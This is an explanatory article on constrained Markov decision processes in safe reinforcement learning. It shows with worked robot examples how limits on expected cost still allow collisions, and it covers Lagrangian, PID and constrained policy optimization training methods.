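# Why constrained Markov decision processes tolerate safety violations, and when that is unacceptable

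## Constrained Markov decision processes and their cost limits

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a task in which an agent, such as a robot or control software, must maximize its reward while keeping its expected cost under a fixed limit. Engineers use the model for communication networks, where the cost may be delay or power. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety requirements, use the cost to count harms such as collisions, falls, or broken objects. Because the limit applies to an average, an agent can stay within it and still have accidents. This is acceptable for some tasks, but for others, such as driving near pedestrians, even one accident may be unacceptable.

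### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a warehouse. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which covers everything relevant, including the robot's position and speed, whether it holds a parcel, and where the people near it are standing. It then takes an *action*, such as driving forward, turning or waiting. The state and the action determine how likely each possible next state is. If a worker ahead might step left or right, the model has a probability for each.

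"Markov" means that the model assumes what happens next depends only on the current state and action. Any effect of the past that matters, such as a half-empty battery, must therefore be part of the state. At each step the robot also receives a *reward*, a number that is high when the task goes well, such as 10 for delivering a parcel and 0 otherwise. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a distribution of starting states.

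A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks its action in each state. It may be random, for instance "at this junction, turn left with probability 0.8". One run of the task is an *episode*, also called a trajectory. The same policy produces different episodes because workers move unpredictably and the robot's own actions may be random. Researchers therefore compare policies by their expected total reward, which is the average total reward over all the episodes a policy could produce, weighted by their probability.

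*Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) describes the usual ways to form that total. In the episodic set-up, the task restarts after a certain number of steps, as a video game does, and the rewards within an episode are added up. If a task has no end, that sum could grow without limit, so the rewards are either discounted or averaged. Discounting multiplies a reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a parcel delivered at step 100 counts about 0.37 times as much as one delivered at step 0. Averaging takes the mean reward per step over an infinitely long run, which gives the present and the future equal weight.

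Discounting makes sense for money, which loses value over time, but the reason to discount parcels is less obvious. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) offers another interpretation, in which discounting represents a run of random length. If the robot has a 1% chance of shutting down for good after every step, its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total, at γ = 0.99, of a robot that never shuts down.

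### Adding a cost and a limit

Nothing so far stops the robot from barging through a crowd to deliver faster. A CMDP adds a second number at every step, the *cost* c, which here is 1 if the robot collides with something at that step and 0 if it does not. It also adds a *cost limit* d. In the discounted form, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the problem is to find the policy that

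maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E is the expectation, the average over the episodes the policy could produce. A policy that satisfies the constraint in the second line is *feasible*, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. A task may have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for energy, each with its own limit.

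The long-run average form replaces the second line with

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) · E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d.

Here d is a rate, so a limit of 0.001 allows one collision per thousand steps in the long run. Experimenters who work with fixed-length episodes often use a third version, the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, where d limits the expected number of steps with a collision in each episode.

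The value of d therefore means little until one knows which sum it limits. Take a robot that collides, on average, at one step in forty, at a steady rate:

| What the limit applies to | Expected cost of this robot |
|---|---|
| Average cost per step | 0.025 |
| Undiscounted sum over an episode of 1,000 steps | 25 |
| Discounted sum with γ = 0.99 | 2.5 |

Aggarwal and colleagues write their cost limit as zero, but this does not forbid collisions, because they allow negative costs. Subtracting the original limit d from the cost of every step turns "at most d" into "at most 0", so they can use zero without loss of generality.

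Some papers instead constrain a reward to stay *above* a threshold. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a 1996 operations research paper, maximises one discounted reward under inequality constraints on other rewards. Paternain and colleagues in effect give the agent a reward of 1 for each step inside a desired set of states and require the average reward to exceed a threshold close to 1. This is equivalent to limiting a cost. If a step outside the set costs 1 and a step inside it costs 0, then requiring the agent to be inside for at least 99% of steps on average allows exactly the same policies as requiring an average cost of at most 0.01.

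### From queues to robots

Operations researchers were adding constraints to Markov decision processes by 1970. The standard reference, Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), studies a single controller that minimises one cost while keeping others under set bounds. Altman had network engineering objectives in mind, such as short delays, few lost packets and high throughput, and one chapter covers controlling the flow into a single-server queue.

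A later survey, Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, explains why network engineers needed constraints. Older networks each carried one kind of traffic. Newer ones mixed voice, video and data, which tolerate different amounts of delay and loss. A single score for the whole network would have hidden those differences, so engineers set separate bounds for each kind of traffic.

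Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to adopt the model. Chow, Nachum and colleagues wrote in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that CMDPs had "not been very popular in RL" because the classical solution methods need known transition probabilities and a manageable number of states, and a learning robot has neither. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues had already addressed this problem with constrained policy optimization, an algorithm that trains neural-network policies on simulated walking robots and guarantees that each update nearly satisfies the constraints.

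In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI proposed in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that constrained reinforcement learning become the main formalism for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without doing harm. They argued that without a constraint, the designer has to penalize each collision by subtracting some amount from the reward, and no one can check before training which amount will produce the desired level of safety. The agent learns to collide if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. A constraint lets the designer specify the safety requirement directly, as a limit.

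Ray and colleagues also argued that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit marks this point. This holds well for packet delay, but it is much less clear that it holds for collisions with people at any limit above zero. They acknowledged another objection, that someone still has to write a cost function that captures the harm, and replied that agents could learn cost functions from human data, as they learn reward functions.

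Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the CMDP the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning. Other kinds of constraint exist, but McMahan (2025) notes that most work still focuses on limiting an expected value.

### The limit of 25

Along with their proposal, Ray and colleagues presented a test suite, which OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) announced to the public. In its 18 constrained environments, a simulated robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box. The things to avoid are danger zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, and moving objects called gremlins. The cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever the source, and 0 at any other step.

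Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in their experiments, with no discounting and episodes of 1,000 steps. A policy therefore meets the limit if it averages at most 25 steps per episode in unsafe contact with something, which is 2.5% of its time, or a cost rate of 0.025 per step. Each unsafe step counts equally, so ten consecutive steps in one danger zone add as much cost as ten separate bumps, and a gentle touch counts the same as a crash.

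Safety Gym's environments supply the costs, but the limit of 25 is not part of the suite. Whoever designs the system chooses the limit, which Ray and colleagues describe as a hyperparameter. The same arithmetic applies to Safety Gymnasium, the successor suite, when an experimenter sets a limit of 25 on the undiscounted cost of a 1,000-step episode. This limit is a target for comparing algorithms, and nothing in the set-up ties it to a level of harm that anyone would accept from a real robot.

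### Why the form is convenient

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write that the expected-cost constraint is popular because it has the same structure as the reward. Both are expected sums over time, so most of the tools built for one work for the other.

The clearest example is the value function, which gives the total reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards under its policy. Much of reinforcement learning consists of ways to estimate this function, and the same methods estimate future cost if r is replaced with c. Achiam and colleagues define a full set of value functions for costs by making this substitution.

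If reward and cost use the same discount factor, the expected total of r − λc equals the expected total of r minus λ times the expected total of c, for any fixed number λ. An agent that maximises r − λc is therefore solving an ordinary MDP without constraints, and can use any existing MDP algorithm. λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels out. Kushwaha and colleagues give the usual rule for finding λ, which is to raise it while the expected cost exceeds d and lower it while the expected cost is below d. Many learning algorithms for CMDPs build on this rule.

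For small problems with known probabilities there is an exact method, linear programming over visit frequencies. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, set it out for the discounted case. Instead of searching over policies, one searches over the numbers x(s, a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. These shares add up to 1. The expected reward is then, up to a constant factor, the sum of x(s, a) · r(s, a) over all states and actions, which is linear in the unknowns. The program is:

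maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), with every x(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in s′. The last condition requires the time spent in a state to match the flow into it. The safety requirement adds only one constraint to a program that would be needed without it. Once the solver has found the shares, dividing x(s, a) by the total share of s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in state s.

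Suppose the parcel robot chooses once per episode between a short route through a busy hall, with an expected reward of 10 and 0.3 expected collisions, and a longer route, with an expected reward of 6 and 0.05 expected collisions. The limit is 0.1 expected collisions per episode, without discounting. Always taking the short route would exceed the limit, while always taking the long one would earn less reward than the limit allows. The best policy takes the short route in one episode out of five on average, which brings expected collisions to exactly 0.1 and expected reward to 6.8. The corresponding Lagrange multiplier is λ = 16, at which both routes score 5.2 after subtracting λ times the expected collisions from the expected reward.

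An optimal policy for a CMDP typically chooses some actions at random, whereas an ordinary MDP with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic optimal policy. Zadorojniy and Shwartz restate a theorem of Altman's that, with one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

### Where a limit on the average fits

The model suits any quantity whose harm depends on its total. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a wireless sensor that earns one unit of reward for each packet it delivers to a server. Sending at higher power raises the chance of success, but the sensor must keep its average power consumption under a limit. A sensible policy waits while the channel is poor and transmits when the channel improves or the queue grows long. A burst of heavy use does no damage in itself, because the sensor can offset it by using less power later.

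Zadorojniy and Shwartz start from the related trade-off between power and delay in networks, where one late packet matters far less than a persistently slow connection. Gradual wear on a motor or bearing is similar if the damage builds up roughly in proportion to use. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that vaccination policy in an epidemic is subject to a similar budget when doses are short.

Chow and colleagues cite robot motion planning, resource allocation and finance as fields where it is more natural to define safety over a whole trajectory than over single states and actions. Yet they introduce the need for safety with the example of a robot that should avoid actions that irrevocably harm its hardware, and safe behavior afterwards cannot make up for damage of that kind.

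## How a cost limit lets violations through

Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the parcel robot's trip, everything else has a cost of 0, and the cost limit d is 0.1. Each trip is one episode, so an episode's total cost is either 0 or 1. A CMDP compares d with the average of these costs over episodes and starting states. Some versions also discount the costs or average them over an infinitely long run. Each of these operations can make a policy feasible even though it causes collisions, and the policy with the highest reward often does cause them.

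### Averaging over episodes

Without discounting, the robot's expected cost equals the probability that a trip ends in a collision. A limit of 0.1 therefore allows a collision on one trip in ten. At 20 trips a day, a robot that meets this limit could average two collisions a day for as long as it stays in service.

If the episode continues after a violation, costs can accumulate, and the average also doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with a limit of d = 25. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well under the limit, although one episode in ten has a cost of four times the limit. A more extreme policy could spend all 1,000 steps of one episode in forty in contact with an obstacle and touch nothing in the other 39. Its mean cost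 would be exactly 25, the same as that of a policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode, so both would satisfy the constraint equally.

A limit d on average cost also limits how many episodes can have a high cost. By Markov's inequality, the share of episodes that cost k or more is at most d/k. With d = 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more, and at most 2.5% can cost 1,000 or more. For any k up to 25, the inequality gives no useful bound, so every episode may contain violations.

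Training by Lagrange multiplier does not correct for this. Tetteh and Fleming point out that the update to λ depends only on the gap between the expected cost and d, so two policies with the same mean cost produce the same update however their costs are distributed. The trained agents they measured had some episodes far worse than the mean. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, raises a related problem in driving. A limit on total cost controls how often unsafe events happen in the long run but allows short bursts of unsafe behavior, and one bad maneuver on a road can be enough to cause harm.

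Descriptions of algorithms can obscure the fact that a cost limit allows violations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps a robot safe "throughout the learning process", with high probability. Safe here means that the policy used in each training episode has an expected cost of at most d, averaged over starting states and random disturbances. The robot could crash in one of those episodes without contradicting the guarantee.

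### Averaging over starting states

The expectation also averages over the states in which trips begin. Suppose 5% of trips start at a loading dock beside a busy doorway, and the robot always hits someone or something when it starts there and never collides otherwise. The policy's expected cost is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05, half the limit, so the policy is feasible even though the robot collides on every trip from the dock.

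*Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) points out that a policy can meet a limit on average cost while some starting states remain unsafe, and that the constraint doesn't show which ones. It calls this a fatal flaw for safety-critical tasks and gives the example of emergency braking. A car that can slow down by at most 5 m/s² needs v²/10 meters to stop from speed v, or 40 meters from 20 m/s. At that speed, no policy can prevent a crash if the car starts 30 meters from an obstacle, but the car can stop in time if it starts 50 meters away. An average over both kinds of start mixes unavoidable crashes with crashes that a better policy would have prevented.

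The same ambiguity applies at the dock, where collisions add 0.05 to the expected cost whether or not they are avoidable. If they are unavoidable, the remaining 0.05 of the limit allows a collision on about one in 19 of the other trips. If they are avoidable, the policy with the highest reward may still accept them, because driving carefully there would take time.

The expected cost also depends on how often each starting state occurs. If a new customer raises the dock's share of trips from 5% to 30%, the same policy's expected cost rises from 0.05 to 0.3. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) finds the same dependence in tasks where a controller must reach a goal without entering forbidden states. Whether any policy can meet the required safety level depends on a weighted average over starting states, so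 some may fall short of that level if others exceed it.

Ma and colleagues propose applying the limit separately to every start from which some policy could meet it. This would rule out the avoidable collisions at the dock. But each limit is still on the expected cost, so with d = 0.1, one trip in ten from any such start could end in a collision.

### Discounting

With γ = 0.99, a collision at step t adds only 0.99ᵗ to the discounted cost. The table shows this cost for a robot that crashes at the same step on every trip.

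| Step of the crash | Discounted cost | Within d = 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 69 | 0.50 | no |
| 230 | 0.099 | yes |
| 500 | 0.0066 | yes |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | yes |

A policy that is certain to crash at step t is still feasible if t is at least ln d / ln γ, where d is the cost limit and γ is the discount factor. For d = 0.1, this cut-off is step 22 with γ = 0.9, step 230 with γ = 0.99 and step 2,302 with γ = 0.999. A robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches step 230 after 23 seconds. A designer who picks γ to suit the reward also sets this cut-off, perhaps without meaning to.

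The designer can give the cost its own discount factor, as in Wachi and colleagues' formulation, and set it closer to 1. This delays the cut-off but does not remove it. When the reward and cost have different discount factors, r − λc also no longer defines an ordinary MDP, as it does in the standard form.

Discounting would be harmless if the robot had a 1% chance of shutting down for good after every step. Only about one trip in ten would then last until step 230, and 0.099 would be the true probability of a crash. For a robot that normally finishes its trips, 0.099 understates that probability. For this reason, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, discount the reward but insist that the probability of failure stay undiscounted.

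*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how far the probability of a violation can exceed the cost limit when episodes have a fixed length. Without discounting, keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below a level δ also keeps the probability of any violation below δ. With discounting, the probability can exceed δ by an amount that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. The designer can restore the exact guarantee by multiplying the discounted limit by γᵀ, where T is the last step, but in long episodes this makes the limit very strict for early violations. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a limit of 0.1 becomes about 0.000004. The robot could then collide at step 0 on only about four trips in a million, but at step 1,000 on one trip in ten.

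### Averaging over an infinite run

For a limit on the long-run average cost, suppose that a collision no longer ends the run because a worker sets the robot upright and it continues. Any finite number of collisions then averages out to zero, so a robot that hit a thousand people in its first week and none afterwards would have a long-run average cost of 0.

A robot can keep colliding forever and still have a long-run average cost of zero if the gaps between collisions grow fast enough. A robot that collides at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has seven collisions in its first million steps and ten in its first billion. If each collision has a cost of 1, the average cost per step falls from 0.000007 to 0.00000001 and approaches 0, so the robot meets a long-run average limit of 0.1 and would meet even a limit of 0.

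Some models rule out such patterns by assumption. For most of their results, Aggarwal and colleagues assume that the process is ergodic, which implies that the robot can get from any state to any other under every policy. If the model has finitely many states, a robot following a fixed policy then returns to each of them at a steady positive rate. If one of those states is a collision, its collisions count toward the average. But the assumption also excludes wrecks from which the robot never recovers, which matter most for safety.

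Omidi and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the system can never leave a forbidden state once it has entered. They count 1 for every step spent there, so a robot that crashes at step 50 has a long-run average of 1, while a robot that never crashes has an average of 0. They prove that the expected long-run average equals the probability of ever crashing, so a limit of 0.1 allows one run in ten to end in a crash. If the designer instead counted 1 only at the moment of impact, a robot that crashed in every run would have a long-run average of 0. The choice between these two ways of counting matters more here than the value of d.

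### Why the best policy uses the whole allowance

A limit of 0.1 does not require the robot to collide, but maximizing the reward usually leads it to collide as often as the limit allows, as in the earlier choice between the busy hall and the longer route. In a simpler example, a collision again ends the trip and there is no discounting. A safe route has an expected reward of 1 and no collisions, and a risky route has an expected reward of 2 and a collision probability of 0.2. The best policy takes each route on half its trips, for an expected reward of 1.5 and a collision probability of exactly 0.1. The robot therefore spends half its trips on the risky route, which would break the limit if it were used every time.

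This follows from complementary slackness, a general condition that Ma and colleagues apply to individual starting states. At the optimum, either the expected cost equals the limit or the Lagrange multiplier is zero and the limit makes no difference. If the risky route had a collision probability of only 0.08, the robot would take it on every trip and stay 0.02 below the limit.

Omidi and colleagues show the same thing in a simulated river crossing. A ship tries to reach a port in random wind, and it fails if it hits an island or crosses the edge of the river. In a patch of shallow water it can give up and anchor safely for good. They computed the optimal policy for several limits on the probability of failure:

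| Allowed probability of failure | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

Under the two tighter limits, the ship fails exactly as often as the limit allows. Under the loosest one, the best plan for reaching the port fails slightly less often than allowed, so the limit has no effect.

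To use the full allowance, an optimal policy often has to randomize, and when it does so can matter. In another example from Omidi and colleagues, a system can wait where it is or try for a goal. Each try has a 90% chance of changing nothing. Suppose that when a try does change something, the system crashes with probability 0.2 and reaches the goal with probability 0.8. If it tries with the same small probability at every step, it will eventually crash or reach the goal, so its overall chance of crashing is 0.2 however rarely it tries. With a limit of 0.1, the only feasible policy of this kind is to wait forever. If the system instead tosses a fair coin once at the start to decide whether to try at every step or never try, it crashes in 10% of runs and reaches the goal in 40%.

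Optimal policies need only a little of this randomness, but even one random choice is hard to defend after an accident. Lee and colleagues require deterministic policies so that people can explain what the system did. In the two-route example, banning the coin toss would leave only the safe route, which removes every collision and lowers the reward from 1.5 to 1. Banning randomness would not always remove every collision, because with many routes of slightly different risk, a deterministic policy could also come close to the cost limit.

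### The implied price of a collision

Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would let the robot take the risky route on 55% of trips instead of 50%, and its expected reward would rise from 1.50 to 1.55. That is 0.05 more reward for 0.01 more collisions per trip, or 5 per collision. This ratio is the Lagrange multiplier λ at the optimum.

The implied penalty of 5 per collision is the difference in reward between the routes divided by the difference in collision probability, (2 − 1)/0.2. Nobody chose it. If the risky route gave a reward of only 1.1, the implied penalty would be 0.5, and if it gave 11, the penalty would be 50. In both cases the robot would still take that route on half its trips and cause just as many collisions, even though at 1.1 the benefit would be a tenth as large. The harm to the person it hits is the same in all three cases.

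Suppose the designer replaces the limit with a fixed penalty of 20 per collision. The robot collides on one in five trips along the risky route, so when the reward for that route is 2, its score is 2 − 20 × 0.2 = −2, and the robot never takes it. When the reward is 11, the score is 7, and the robot takes it every time. The number of collisions therefore varies with the rewards under a fixed penalty, whereas a limit caps that number and lets the effective penalty per collision vary. This difference is much of the answer to an exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) on why a large negative reward for collisions is not the same as a safety constraint.

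The number of arrivals gained per additional wreck also depends on how tight the limit is. In the river crossing, loosening the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 gains about 3.2 arrivals in port for each additional wreck. Loosening it further, from 0.15 to the unconstrained failure probability of 0.331, gains only about 1.5. A designer who thinks that a wreck outweighs two arrivals should therefore not loosen the limit all the way, but the limit doesn't specify how many arrivals a wreck outweighs. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a paper on training under hard safety constraints, argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and sets the limit, d, to zero.

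### Haviv's objection

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it may reach later, which is known as Bellman's principle of optimality. This fits common sense, since once the robot reaches a junction, the best way to continue should not depend on what would have happened elsewhere. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the only optimal policy for a CMDP can violate this principle.

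Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, repeat Haviv's numerical example. The process begins with a random move that the agent doesn't control. With probability 0.5, it enters a region that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent makes its only choice. Action a leads to a region that earns $10 per step, and action b leads to one that earns $20 per step but where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states. The limit on the expected share of time in bad states is 12.5%.

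Choosing b gives an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the optimal policy must choose a. Yet an agent that started at y would choose b, because 0.1 is under the limit and b pays twice as much. The agent at y gives up $10 a step because of a region it can no longer enter.

In Haviv's example, bad luck elsewhere makes the agent too cautious. The reverse is more worrying for safety, and Chong and colleagues give an example. A person plays a lottery with a very small chance of winning, and the expected share of time they spend broke must not exceed 30%. If they lose, this limit rules out buying a yacht, which would leave them broke 40% of the time. If they win, they can save the money or squander it. When the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander it, because winning is so rare that going broke afterwards barely changes the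 average, not because winners have more to spend.

The same thing can happen at the loading dock. If collisions there are avoidable but driving carefully takes time, the optimal policy may send the robot straight into the doorway whenever it starts at the dock, because the other 95% of trips are free of collisions. The robot's good record in the rest of the warehouse does not justify hitting someone standing in the doorway.

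### Replies to Haviv

Chong and colleagues answer first that a form of Bellman's principle survives if the limit changes along the way. For a state that the process reaches with probability p, in examples like these, the remaining limit is

(d − (1 − p) × expected cost in the other cases) / p.

In Haviv's example, the remaining limit is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05. Action b exceeds this limit, so a is the right choice. At the dock, the remaining limit is (0.1 − 0.95 × 0)/0.05 = 2. No trip can cost more than 1, so the limit does not restrict the robot there.

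This settles the mathematical puzzle, and it can be defended as a view of the whole plan, since an operator who cares only about the total number of collisions across a fleet has no reason to care where they happen. But Chong and colleagues concede that it does not answer Haviv's complaint. They cite Shapiro's requirement of time consistency, under which a decision should not depend on scenarios that the decision-maker already knows cannot happen. The remaining limit violates this requirement because it depends on such scenarios.

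Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which applies the limit to each run separately. The long-run average cost must stay under the limit with probability one, a condition that *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) had already studied. Lottery winners could still buy a yacht, but only if their winnings covered it, because the runs in which they win would have to meet the limit too. But in Haviv's own example, no policy is feasible under this constraint, because half of all runs enter the region with 20% bad states whatever the agent does. Haviv noted this problem and offered no solution. The constraint also allows any finite number of collisions in every run, because it still limits a long-run average.

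Chong and colleagues suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the designer would limit the bad states in the two regions reachable from y and ignore the region that the agent cannot avoid. The agent would then choose b, as intuition suggests, but the overall share of time in bad states would be 0.15, which is too high for a designer who wanted at most 0.125 in total. This approach works if the limit is for judging the agent's choices, but not if it is for capping the harm that people suffer, because that harm includes the unavoidable part.

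Lee and colleagues go further and require the limit on failure to hold in every state where some action can meet it. In other states, the agent must take the least unsafe action. This removes the dependence on luck elsewhere, but it can stop a simple learning algorithm from settling on a policy. In their example, an agent chooses between left, a short path that often ends in failure, and right, a longer and safer one. The limit on the probability of failure is 0.85, set high only for illustration. Always going left fails with probability 0.89 and always going right with probability 0.59, so right is the only acceptable policy.

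An agent that currently goes right evaluates going left once and then continuing as before. That would fail with probability 0.82, which is under the limit, and the path is shorter, so the agent switches to left. Once it always goes left, its failure probability is 0.89, which is over the limit, so it switches back and repeats the same mistake forever. Lee and colleagues stop the cycle by making the agent keep all its earlier constraints, so an action it has once found unsafe stays excluded.

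## What agents do with the limit during and after training

A learning agent starts with a more or less random policy and changes it over hundreds or thousands of updates. The policies it tries along the way may have costs far above the limit d. These violations harm no one in a simulator, where only the final policy matters, but an agent that trains in the warehouse can endanger people from the first day. The common training methods do little to prevent harm during training, and tests show that many finished policies also break the limit.

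### The Lagrangian loop

The most widely used algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier λ, the price of one unit of cost, while the agent learns. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set out the loop roughly as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the episodes' costs to estimate the policy's expected cost, J.
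3. Replace λ with λ + K(J − d), or with 0 if that is negative. K is a small step size.
4. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that raises expected reward minus λ times expected cost.
5. Go back to step 1.

With K = 0.01 and d = 25, a mean cost of 75 raises λ by 0.5 in one round, and a mean cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. (With d = 0, the cost can never be below the limit, so λ can never come down, which causes problems of its own.)

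Guessing λ can be hard, and the loop makes it unnecessary. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe region. With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

In step 4, Stooke and colleagues divide the whole expression by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not change the policy wildly. At λ = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and at λ = 9 the cost has 90% of the weight. The policy still moves only a little in each round, so it is never the best response to the current λ. Mathematicians have proved that versions of this loop converge to a feasible policy, but the proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy does. As Stooke and colleagues note, many unsafe policies may therefore run before the penalty is high enough to matter.

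### Why the cost overshoots

A toy model shows what goes wrong. At λ = 0, the robot keeps discovering faster and riskier routes, which adds 10 to its expected cost in every round. At λ = 1, the penalty cancels this increase and the cost stays constant. At λ = 2, the cost falls by 10 per round. The limit is 25, K is 0.02, and training starts at a cost of 25 with λ = 0.

| Round | Expected cost | λ after the update |
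|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 2 | 43 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 47 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 35 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.98 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 0.18 |
| 14 | 26 | 0.01 |

The cost peaks in round 4 at almost twice the limit of 25. λ keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it is highest when the cost gets back to 25, and it then pushes the cost down nearly to zero. The robot is now far too cautious. λ falls, the robot returns to the risky routes, and the cycle begins again in round 14. The cost averages almost exactly 25 over these 14 rounds, although it is above 25 in six of them.

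These swings occur because λ is a running total of past excesses. Control engineers call this integral control. A badly tuned integral controller oscillates, with its correction lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the error. Stooke and colleagues found this lag in their training runs, and saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Whether the swings die out depends on the curvature of the reward and the cost, which acts like friction and is absent from the toy model, so the swings there continue forever.

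A larger K makes λ react faster. In the experiments, the swings became shorter and smaller as K grew and eventually disappeared, but the robots earned less reward. At high K, λ jumped between its extremes from one round to the next, and the robots spent many rounds learning only to avoid cost.

### PID control of λ

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a standard controller from engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It sets

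λ = K_P · (J − d) + K_I · I + K_D · D,

or zero if the result is negative. I is the running total of excesses, as before. The first term reacts to the current excess and vanishes as soon as the cost is back at the limit. D is the rise in cost since the last round, or zero if the cost fell, so the last term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

Adding only the first term to the toy model, with K_P = 0.05, lowers the peak cost from 47 to 38. The cost stays within 1 of the limit from round 7 on, but it is above the limit in each of the first seven rounds.

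The experiments gave similar results. The proportional term damped the oscillations at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 on a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons. On several tasks it also reduced the total excess cost over training across a wide range of K_I, while rewards stayed fairly high. The derivative term eliminated overshoot in one demonstration. It also slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a person monitoring the robot more time to step in.

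Later results were less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the PID method and an ordinary Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after a lot of tuning. When a simulated car was trained to drive to goals, the PID method had the lower mean cost during training, 13.7 against 16.7, but a higher 99th percentile, 83 against 64. The PID rule does nothing to prevent this because its only input is the mean cost.

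### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues had already tried to keep the cost near the limit at every update. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimization (CPO), predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it. At each update it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two conditions:

J(old policy) + E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

average divergence between new and old policy ≤ δ.

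A(s, a) is the *cost advantage*, the extra future cost of taking action a in state s instead of following the old policy. The expectation uses the new policy's actions but the states the old policy visited, because the algorithm has data only for those states. The prediction is therefore good only if the new policy visits similar states, so the second condition keeps the two policies close.

CPO recomputes λ each time it solves this problem, so λ doesn't accumulate past violations. If a proposed step fails a check against the data, CPO shortens it. If the cost is so far over the limit that no permitted step would bring it back within the limit, CPO takes the step that lowers the cost fastest, regardless of reward.

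Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's expected discounted cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. This bound can be very loose. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140 over the limit, yet a cost of 1 at every step for ever adds up to a discounted total of only 100. An update with a stronger guarantee exists, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

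CPO did much better in experiments than the bound suggests. In simulations with a point-like robot, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, it brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there. The Lagrangian loop often over- or under-corrected. In one task, the four-legged robot satisfied the constraint until about update 350, when it learned to run and the cost rose faster than λ could adjust. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the point-like robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

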